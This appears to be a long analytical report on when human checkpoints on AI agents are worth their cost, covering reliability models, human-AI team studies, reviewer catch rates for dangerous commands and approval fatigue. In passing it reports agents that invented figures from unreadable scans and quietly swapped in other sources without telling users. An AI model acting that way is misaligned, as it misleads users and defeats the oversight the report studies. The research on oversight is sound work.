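The assumption about redoing work is more doubtful. The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, however often the agent has already failed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks close to its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a segment is one the agent always fails, sending it back wastes money. The checker then has to give the agent new information, take over the segment or abandon it, and the formula has no term for any of these.

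### A test with users

The discussion so far has represented the checker as a number. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied people doing the checking. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning and read through the steps until they found the first error. They then explained the fix and waited while the agent redid the rest.

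The researchers used this behaviour to build a scheduling model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time until the task is done correctly. Unlike the formula above, the model includes the time people spend looking for the error and lets the agent keep the good work it did before the error.

In the main experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised an agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with only a final check. The researchers simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes would be the same in both conditions. They scheduled the checkpoints for agents that get 87.5% to 93% of steps right, on tasks of 8 to 16 steps.

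Intermediate checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The saving depended heavily on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The theory predicts this because an unnoticed early error wastes most of the run, while a late error leaves little to redo and the checks before it find nothing.

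The 13.5% probably overstates the average saving. The main comparison appears to rest on six trials per person that all contained an error, with a seventh, error-free trial added so that people wouldn't always expect one. At the success rates the researchers assumed, nearly a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. Those success rates were also low. Frequent checks clearly save time when an agent gets one step in ten wrong, but a firm with a better agent should expect a smaller gain or none.

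However, the study counted only time, so it left out the benefit of using a checkpoint to stop the agent before it paid for the wrong flight.

Each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checkpoints, because people had fewer steps to think about. So the cost of a check, c, isn't fixed, but grows with the length of the segment. If the entire cost were proportional to the number of steps covered, waiting would save nothing on checking and would only add rework. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that it would then be best to check every step. Wider spacing is worthwhile because part of the cost is fixed, such as the interruption itself and the time it takes to remember what the agent was doing.

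### What a 50% time horizon leaves out

Supporters of full autonomy can reply that ε is falling fast. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and they now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

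Whether a 50% success rate on tasks of that length is good enough depends on what happens to the failures. A firm with an automatic test that detects every failure can discard them and try again, which roughly doubles its computing bill. A firm that sends out 1,000 invoices a day without such a test would send 10 bad ones every day even at a 99% success rate.

Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon reaches 80% success on tasks of about 8.7 hours, 99% on tasks of about 24 minutes and 99.9% on tasks of just over two minutes.

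Even these figures may be too optimistic. The half-life model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. If it is a fifth, the type of curve that METR fits would put the 99% horizon at about 8 minutes instead of 24. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon. METR says this would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

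The trend could still close this gap quickly. If each doubling of the horizon halves the error rate, the 99% horizon would go from 24 minutes to a full working day in about 16 months. But that conversion is shaky, because a steady doubling time doesn't imply a steady fall in the error rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

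METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and most have a clear test of success. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and agents did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful.

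The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations by converting scores on another capability index, so the exact multiples aren't very reliable. But a firm that took its error rate from a benchmark could easily space its checks several times too far apart. It would do better to estimate ε from its own records of where agents went wrong.

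### Fewer checks, by whom?

For a given task, a better agent needs fewer checkpoints, and a good enough one needs only the check at the end. The number of checkpoints falls slowly because the spacing between them grows with the square root of reliability, so an agent that makes a quarter as many errors can go twice as far between checks.

As agents improve, though, firms give them longer tasks. Suppose a firm always assigns tasks so long that its agent finishes only half of them. Under the half-life model, with c = 4, a 200-step task needs a check about every 34 steps, or six in all. Once the agent can finish half of its 2,000-step tasks, the best spacing widens to about 107 steps, but each task needs about 19 checks.

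The formula doesn't apply to irreversible steps, such as payments, at any error rate, because the agent can't redo them. Each one has to have a check before it, regardless of where the regular spacing would put the next check.

The formula also works for both human and automatic checks, since it depends only on what the check costs. Suppose one agent step costs a cent. A one-minute check by a person paid $60 an hour costs $1, while an automatic test might cost a tenth of a cent. With ε at 1%, the best spacing is about 62 steps for the person and 3 for the program. Over a 200-step task, the total cost is about $9.90 if the person checks every 50 steps and about $2.13 if the program checks every 4.

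If a person and a program catch the same errors, the program is clearly the better choice, and the length of the task is no reason to involve a person. The argument that errors build up supports frequent checking, and cheap automated checks are the best way to do it. Adding a person is worthwhile only if they catch harmful errors that the program misses. The formula also assumes that checks are perfect, which overrates human checkers in particular.

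## Whether people and AI together beat either alone

Every human checkpoint adds a cost, so it is worthwhile only if the person improves the work. Researchers can test this by comparing how people alone, AI alone and people working with AI perform the same task. **Augmentation** means that people with AI do better than people alone. **Synergy** means that people with AI do better than both people alone and AI alone.

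Suppose radiologists diagnose 75% of cases correctly, an AI system diagnoses 90%, and radiologists who see the system's answers reach 85%. This is augmentation, because the radiologists improve by ten percentage points with AI, but it isn't synergy, because the AI does better alone. A hospital that already uses the system would lose five points of accuracy by giving a radiologist the final decision. Anyone choosing between full autonomy and a human checkpoint therefore needs to compare the combination with AI alone, which most experiments don't do.

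### The average over 420 papers

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI. Only 171 of those results include a measurement of the AI working alone. AI agents do most of the work for this meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They search for new papers, read them, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis on a schedule. The figures below come from the October 26, 2026 run.

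The experiments measured different outcomes, such as speed, accuracy and creative quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), with a correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by 5 points.

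People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscores about 70% of people without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), a loss of 3.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10.

The same three researchers published a conventional meta-analysis in 2024, mostly on older kinds of AI such as systems that classify or predict. The two collections share almost no studies, but their results are similar:

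| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 synergy estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, so the apparent decline since 2024 could easily be chance.

In some of the experiments behind the negative synergy figure, the person alone did better than the AI alone, so the figure doesn't quite show that AI does better without people. In those cases, the loss from combining them is a reason to leave the AI out. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because the researchers pick the better solo performer after seeing the scores, and the better of two noisy averages tends to have benefited from luck. A firm has to decide who should do the work before it knows who would have done it better.

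The gain from augmentation also depended heavily on who was stronger alone. People gained a lot from AI when it was better than they were at the task, but not when they were the stronger ones. Much of the average gain may therefore come from people adopting a better answer than their own. That is a good reason to buy the AI system, but not a reason to keep the person.

More support for partial automation comes from the finding that teams did better, on both measures, when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This may mean a smaller loss rather than a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis for future experiments, because they tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests, and the result for synergy was only modestly significant (p = 0.031).

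More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so the pooled average is a poor forecast for any particular job. Only 54 experiments contributed to the synergy estimate, and dropping eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from augmentation, so some with disappointing results may not have been published. The automated pipeline is a smaller concern, because an auditing agent from a different developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers.

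A bigger problem for judging autonomy is that g leaves out cost. Some of the experiments count completion time as an outcome, but they don't count the person's pay. A team that matches the AI's quality at ten times the cost scores zero for synergy, the same as a team that matches it for free. Most of these experiments also probably measured the quality of short tasks, since a participant had to sit through them, and few are likely to have involved an agent that ran for hours.

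### Agents on whole jobs

Some studies have tested agents in ways closer to how firms use them. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues chose 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and hired three experienced freelancers for each. The 48 freelancers recorded their screens and could use any software, including AI. The researchers then gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

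On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the OpenHands agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of their failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read the numbers on scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to read the company reports the user supplied and searched for reports online instead.

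Hidden failures like these reduce the agent's price advantage. Suppose the $2.39 agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work costs a third of what the freelancer charges. Each accepted piece then costs about $21, almost all of it from checking and failures. That is not much less than paying the freelancer to do everything.

About a quarter of the freelancers' work sessions involved AI tools. Freelancers who used AI for particular steps finished 24.3% faster than those who used none. Freelancers who relied on AI for the entire task finished 17.7% slower, partly because they spent time reviewing and debugging its output.

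These two figures are only weak support for partial automation because they rest on very few people. By the paper's percentages, about nine freelancers used AI for particular steps and about three used it for the whole task. They also chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues note that those who handed over the whole task tended to have less expertise in it, so they might have been slow anyway. The slower group isn't an example of full autonomy, since its members stayed involved and repaired the AI's work. Its results are closer to a warning that human checkpoints can slow the work down when the AI's output is bad.

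The study also includes one trial of deliberate teamwork. Manus had failed a data-analysis task at the first step because it couldn't navigate the folders. In a second run, a person collected the files and the agent did the analysis. The result was correct and took 68.7% less time than the person had needed alone. The person did the one step that the agent couldn't do, rather than approving its work. The researchers picked this single case from among the agent's failures, and a current agent would probably find the files by itself.

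#### One round of feedback

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested something more like a checkpoint. The researchers work at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and built the benchmark from 322 real jobs that clients had paid for. They chose simple, well-defined, fixed-price jobs. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and marked the agents' work against them. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion the experts had labelled critical or important.

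When an agent failed, the expert explained what was wrong with each criterion it had missed, and the agent tried again:

| Model | Jobs completed on the first try | After one round of feedback | Failed jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19% |

The gains are substantial, but it isn't clear how much the person contributed to them. The results include no condition in which the agents tried again without feedback, and a second attempt often succeeds by luck. The feedback was also unusually good, because an expert with a written list of criteria told the agent exactly which ones it had failed. Most reviewers don't have time to do that.

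Yi and colleagues turn the results into a rule for when feedback is worth paying for. If it raises the success rate from s₁ to s₂ and the average cost per job from c₁ to c₂, it pays off when the value of a finished job exceeds

**V\* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)**

If a round of feedback adds $10 to the average cost of a job, the 11.5-point gain for Claude Sonnet 4 is worth buying on jobs worth more than about $87. On cheaper jobs, the client is better off accepting more failures. This calculation assumes that a failed job is merely worth nothing, but a failure may also do damage. In that case, feedback is worth buying when the job's value plus the loss from a failure exceeds the threshold. A $20 job that would cause $500 of damage if it failed would easily justify the $10.

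#### Tasks chosen because AI fails them

The clearest example of synergy comes from programming. In *CentaurEval* (2026), Luo, Ni and colleagues gave 45 computer science students and recent graduates four tasks each, two with the coding assistant Copilot and two without any AI, with up to an hour for each. The participants solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with Copilot. The best AI model working alone, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 3 of 450.

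The last figure is low because the researchers designed the problems to be hard for AI. They added vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to ordinary programming problems, and kept a problem only if the standard model solved at most 5% of its versions and the other leading models at most 10%. They also added tedious parts that would slow down a person working without AI. The experiment therefore shows that some tasks require both people and AI, but not how common such tasks are in paid work.

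The study gives some idea of what the people contributed. In one condition, a researcher fixed only procedural failures and gave no help with the substance. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate from 0.67% to just 2.89%, so the agent's main problem was not understanding what the task required. The AI also helped the participants, about half of whom said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach because the AI suggested it.

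The agents in these three studies are all from 2025, and time horizons have grown so much since then that the failure rates are well out of date. Luo and colleagues expect agents to eventually solve some of their benchmark's tasks alone, and they present the benchmark partly as a way to track when that happens. Some researchers want many more benchmarks that test people and AI as a team. If developers measure only what agents do alone, they can't tell whether a person still adds anything.

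### Why a person can make the result worse

Seeing an AI system's answer would not make a perfectly rational person's decisions worse, because they could ignore it and would use it only as far as it helped. The same holds for a rational reviewer of an agent's work. So the average loss in the meta-analysis must come largely from how real people combine the AI's answers with their own knowledge.

Combining two sources of evidence is most valuable when they are independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people are so numerous. If both flag the patient and they rely on different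 evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

Now suppose the doctor and the AI system rely on the same evidence. The odds of a disease start even, and a shadow on an X-ray multiplies them by four, so the doctor puts the chance at 80%. The AI system analyzes the same X-ray and also reports 80%. A doctor who treats this as independent confirmation, a mistake economists call correlation neglect, multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 94%. The right answer is still 80%, because the AI system's report adds no new evidence.

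#### When AI alone wins

Amin and colleagues build a model to find out when this mistake matters enough to make the team worse than the AI. A person and an AI system both estimate an unknown quantity, such as the price a house will sell for. Each of them has seen some of the available clues. The model needs four numbers:

- τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows at the start
- τ_H is the precision of the person's evidence
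- τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has

Precision is one divided by the variance, so more clues mean higher precision and smaller errors. The expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. A person who sees the AI's estimate averages it with their own and with the starting knowledge, and weights each by its precision as if they were all independent. Their expected error is

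**1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A**

The first term is the error they would make if the evidence were independent. The second is the extra error that overlap causes, partly because shared clues add no information and partly because the person counts them twice.

For example, if all three precisions are 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.5 alone. If the person already knows 60% of the AI's clues, their combined error is 0.467, a small improvement. If the person already knows 85% of them, the combined error is 0.522, which is worse than either alone. A perfectly rational person with the same information would get 0.481.

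Seeing the AI's estimate helps the person whenever overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if the AI is strong enough, with τ_A greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). At low or moderate overlap, the AI does better on its own than the person does with its help once

**τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ**

With τ₀ and τ_H still at 1, the best choice depends on the AI's precision as follows:

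| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | Below 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The range in which a person and an AI should work together narrows as their knowledge overlaps more. In this example, it disappears once the overlap reaches 75%.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people and AI together if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. A better AI system doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the person knows. If it picks up new clues at random from the same pool, the share that the person already has stays about the same while τ_A grows past the threshold. Amin and colleagues suggest delaying this by training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, and by designing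 interfaces that help people see which part of the AI's evidence is new.

The conclusion also depends on the AI having access to enough of the evidence. If much of what matters is out of its reach, such as a remark a customer made on the phone, its precision stops growing and may never cross the threshold. Such private knowledge is the strongest reason in this model for keeping a person involved, and a better AI doesn't remove that reason unless someone also gives it the information.

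#### What people actually did

The model assumes that people trust the AI exactly as much as its accuracy deserves. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found otherwise in an empirical follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They used records from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone first, then saw an AI model's response and could change their answers.

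AI raised these workers' accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. But those who saw answers from GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. They lost more correct answers than they gained by overruling the model. With the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the workers scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show that either was more accurate.

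The main problem was distrust. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight a rational person would have given it. Double-counting contributed little. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and their data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored it completely.

A person who distrusts the AI can make joint decisions worse than the AI's own, even when their information doesn't overlap. If the person gives the AI a fraction β of the proper weight, and β is below one half, the AI does better alone once its precision is more than 1/(1 − 2β) times the person's. When β is 28.5%, that factor is 2.3. On a yes-or-no question, a person who is right 70% of the time would then reduce the accuracy of any AI system that is right more than about 79% of the time.

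The same distrust protects people from bad AI. According to the formula for correlation neglect, people as sceptical as these workers would do worse with AI than without it only if they already had more than about 86% of its evidence. Someone who gave the AI full weight could do worse at 50%. Telling people to trust AI more therefore helps when the AI is strong, but does harm when it is weak and repeats what they already know.

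Kong and colleagues also simulated how the workers would have done if they had weighed the two answers better. When worker and AI disagreed, a rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and its accuracy was 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers had. The workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule didn't take into account.

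These workers aren't much like professional reviewers, since they answered exam questions outside their own field, and both models are old. A reviewer at a checkpoint also usually sees the agent's work before forming an opinion, which makes a tired or trusting reviewer more likely to approve work they should have stopped. But the results do show that reviewers can reject good work as well as catch errors. The break-even rule counts good work wrongly rejected as part of the review cost, c. With a strong agent and a sceptical reviewer, this loss could exceed the value of the errors caught, and a firm that records only the number of errors caught won't notice.

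### Giving each case to one or the other

If people are bad at combining their judgment with the AI's, a firm can give some cases to the AI and others to a person, so that nobody has to weigh two opinions.

The best-known evidence for doing this comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied what information professional radiologists could see. Showing them the AI's predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists made both mistakes described above. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

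Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The revised paper (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) adds that full automation may not be best when people have information that the AI doesn't. Both points count against the most common form of checkpoint, in which a person reviews everything the AI produces, but a person who takes over some of the cases can still be very useful.

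#### What happens as human time gets dearer

How many cases should go to people depends on what their time costs. To work this out, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used the radiology experiment's data on 159 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. They trained software to choose, for each X-ray, between the AI's prediction, a radiologist working alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Then they tested it on 65 X-rays it hadn't seen.

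The score is one minus the distance between the stated probability of disease and the truth. A radiologist who says 80% scores 0.8 if the patient has the disease and 0.2 if not. The cost of consulting a radiologist is in the same units, so a cost of 0.05 means that a consultation is worthwhile only if it brings the diagnosis at least five percentage points closer to the truth. The two conditions in the test were airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest:

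| Cost of a consultation | Lungs: cases with a radiologist | Lungs: score | Heart and chest: cases with a radiologist | Heart and chest: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 0.795 | 78.5% | 0.768 |
| 0.02 | 53.8% | 0.774 | 1.5% | 0.767 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 0.720 | 0% | 0.768 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0% | 0.768 |

As consultations become more expensive, the software sends fewer cases to people, until the AI does everything. This follows from how the problem is set up. For the heart and chest condition, a radiologist took part in nearly four-fifths of cases when consultations were free, but the score was the same as for the AI alone. For the lung condition, radiologists raised the score by almost ten points. A hospital that set one level of automation for all its X-rays would waste its radiologists' time on one condition or lose accuracy on the other.

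The software seems to have withdrawn the radiologists from the lung cases too early. Had it kept them on 93.8% of those cases at a cost of 0.05, its score after subtracting that cost would have been about 0.748 instead of 0.716. The test had only 65 X-rays, so this could be bad luck, but it shows how easily a firm that relies on such software could cut too many people.

One result seems to conflict with the advice to avoid AI-assisted radiologists. When every X-ray had to be handled the same way, and consultations were free or cost 0.02, the best arrangement was a radiologist who saw the AI's prediction. This scored 0.771 for the lungs, well above the AI's 0.697, but 0.743 for the heart and chest, below the AI's 0.768. The result and the advice are compatible, because an arrangement that does fairly well on every case may be the best choice for few individual cases. A hospital that can't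 sort its cases in advance might reasonably have a radiologist with AI read all of them, as long as radiologists' time is cheap.

#### Keeping the judgments separate

What the person sees also matters. Gao and colleagues call people "impressionable" because their answers depend on how the AI's advice reaches them. They cite an experiment in which people did better when the system told them it had passed them a case but didn't show its prediction. Hiding the prediction prevents double-counting but also loses whatever information the prediction contained.

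A test with house prices suggests that choosing between separate human and AI judgments captures most of the benefit of combining them. For each house, the software could use a person's first estimate of the sale price, use the prediction of either of two AI models, or request that the person revise their estimate after seeing an AI prediction. Always using the better AI model gave an average error of 13.4%. When revisions were too expensive to request, the software chose among the first estimate and the two AI predictions, and the error fell to 10.6%. When revisions were free, the error was only slightly lower, at 10.5%, and the software requested them in fewer than 3% of cases.

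The gain cost more than the researchers counted, however, because they included only the cost of revisions, and somebody had to estimate the price of every house before the software could choose. A firm that pays for every first estimate saves nothing on labour. To save labour, it has to assign each case before a person spends any time on it.

This is easier for X-rays than for most agents' work. The X-ray software could learn from hundreds of images, each with the AI's prediction, the radiologists' judgments and a reliable diagnosis. A firm that uses an agent for customer complaints or contracts usually has no such record, and the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute if it makes up numbers when it can't read a bill. The firm can build a record by having a person and the agent separately handle the same random sample of cases, then finding out later who was right. The sample costs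 extra, but it also lets the firm estimate what its people add on its own cases with its current agent.

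## What human approval catches and what it costs

Whether a human checkpoint is worth its cost depends heavily on q, the share of harmful errors that the reviewer catches. To measure q for the approval of individual actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

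Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, the automated check that now replaces approval prompts by default, blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers would have added little to the automated check. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have blocked about 16. Auto mode, in turn, blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

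To put these rates into money, suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person paid $60 an hour takes ten seconds to answer a prompt, and an automated check costs a tenth of a cent. The break-even rule then gives the smallest loss per dangerous command at which each check pays for itself:

| Check | Dangerous commands stopped | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 17% | $980 |
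| Person, average | 13.6% | $1,230 |
| Person, after 50 prompts | 5% | $3,330 |
| Automated check | 89% | $1.12 |
| Person added to the automated check | a further 0.6% | about $29,000 |

Deleting a production database could easily cost more than $29,000, so it may be worth having a person approve that command, even an inattentive one. For routine commands, human approval costs far more than it saves.

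There is good reason to doubt that the 13.6% catch rate applies everywhere. Anthropic sells the agent, built the automated check, and benefits if customers can leave the agent running. The testers weren't working on their own code, and nothing they cared about could break. An engineer will probably read a command more carefully if it would delete her own company's data. The figure is best treated as the catch rate of people with little at stake, and a careful reviewer's rate could well be several times higher.

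### What users do with real prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the commands if 99% were safe.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of **approval fatigue**, the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many similar requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were loose enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, so manual approval caught nothing in those sessions.

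Users of the same product also review plans before approving them, and they reject 39%. Plans come up much less often than permission prompts, and they contain choices the user is likely to have a view on. The rejections suggest that people are reading the plans, but they aren't necessarily caught errors, since a harmless plan may not be what the user wanted.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

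This comparison is weaker than it looks because it leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. If the safety systems flag harmless auto-mode sessions more readily, the auto-mode percentage falls even if auto mode is no safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Self-selection affects the productivity figure too. Users at team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Keen users tend to adopt new features early and may already have been more productive. Pull requests also vary a lot in size and quality. Removing the prompts may therefore have caused much less than a 25% increase.

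Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. By November 12 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though sessions launched by a script still start in manual mode. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

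### Errors in finished work

A reviewer can see a dangerous command in the approval prompt but may not be able to see an error in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

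Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, partly because fixing code takes time.

The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, while the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which gives some reason to doubt that people get better at supervising agents simply by using them.

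A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, so the size of the drop isn't reliable. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions turned out. Some of that improvement is probably due to practice, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

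But careful reading takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Why people stop looking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People can't keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also lose the skill and the awareness of the plant's state that they need to take over. Better automation therefore leaves them less prepared for its rare failures.

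Reviewers of AI agents are in much the same position, but they also have their own work to finish. Misjudging the AI makes things worse. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better model frees them to take on more projects, and total output rises. If they overrate it, they put too little effort into each project, and over a certain range a larger model leaves the team worse off.

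### The price of finding a rare error

Even a reviewer who catches every error becomes poor value as errors get rarer. Suppose each check costs $2. If 5% of outputs contain an error, the firm pays for 20 checks on average, or $40, to find one. If 0.1% do, it pays for 1,000 checks, or $2,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the cost of finding one rises to about $290 in the first case and $14,700 in the second.

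Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that the problem is worse if reviewers respond to incentives. A firm usually can't observe how carefully a reviewer checked the AI's output, only whether the finished work was right, so it might pay a bonus for each correct output. But a reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right.

Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort and would catch any error. Checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by the error rate, so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if the error rate times the bonus exceeds $2. The bonus must be at least $40 at an error rate of 5% and $2,000 at 0.1%. These bonuses are the same size as before, but the firm now pays one for every correct output instead of for every error found. At 0.1%, it would have to pay about $2,000 per output to obtain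 $2 worth of effort. Bastani and Cachon call this the **human–AI contracting paradox**.

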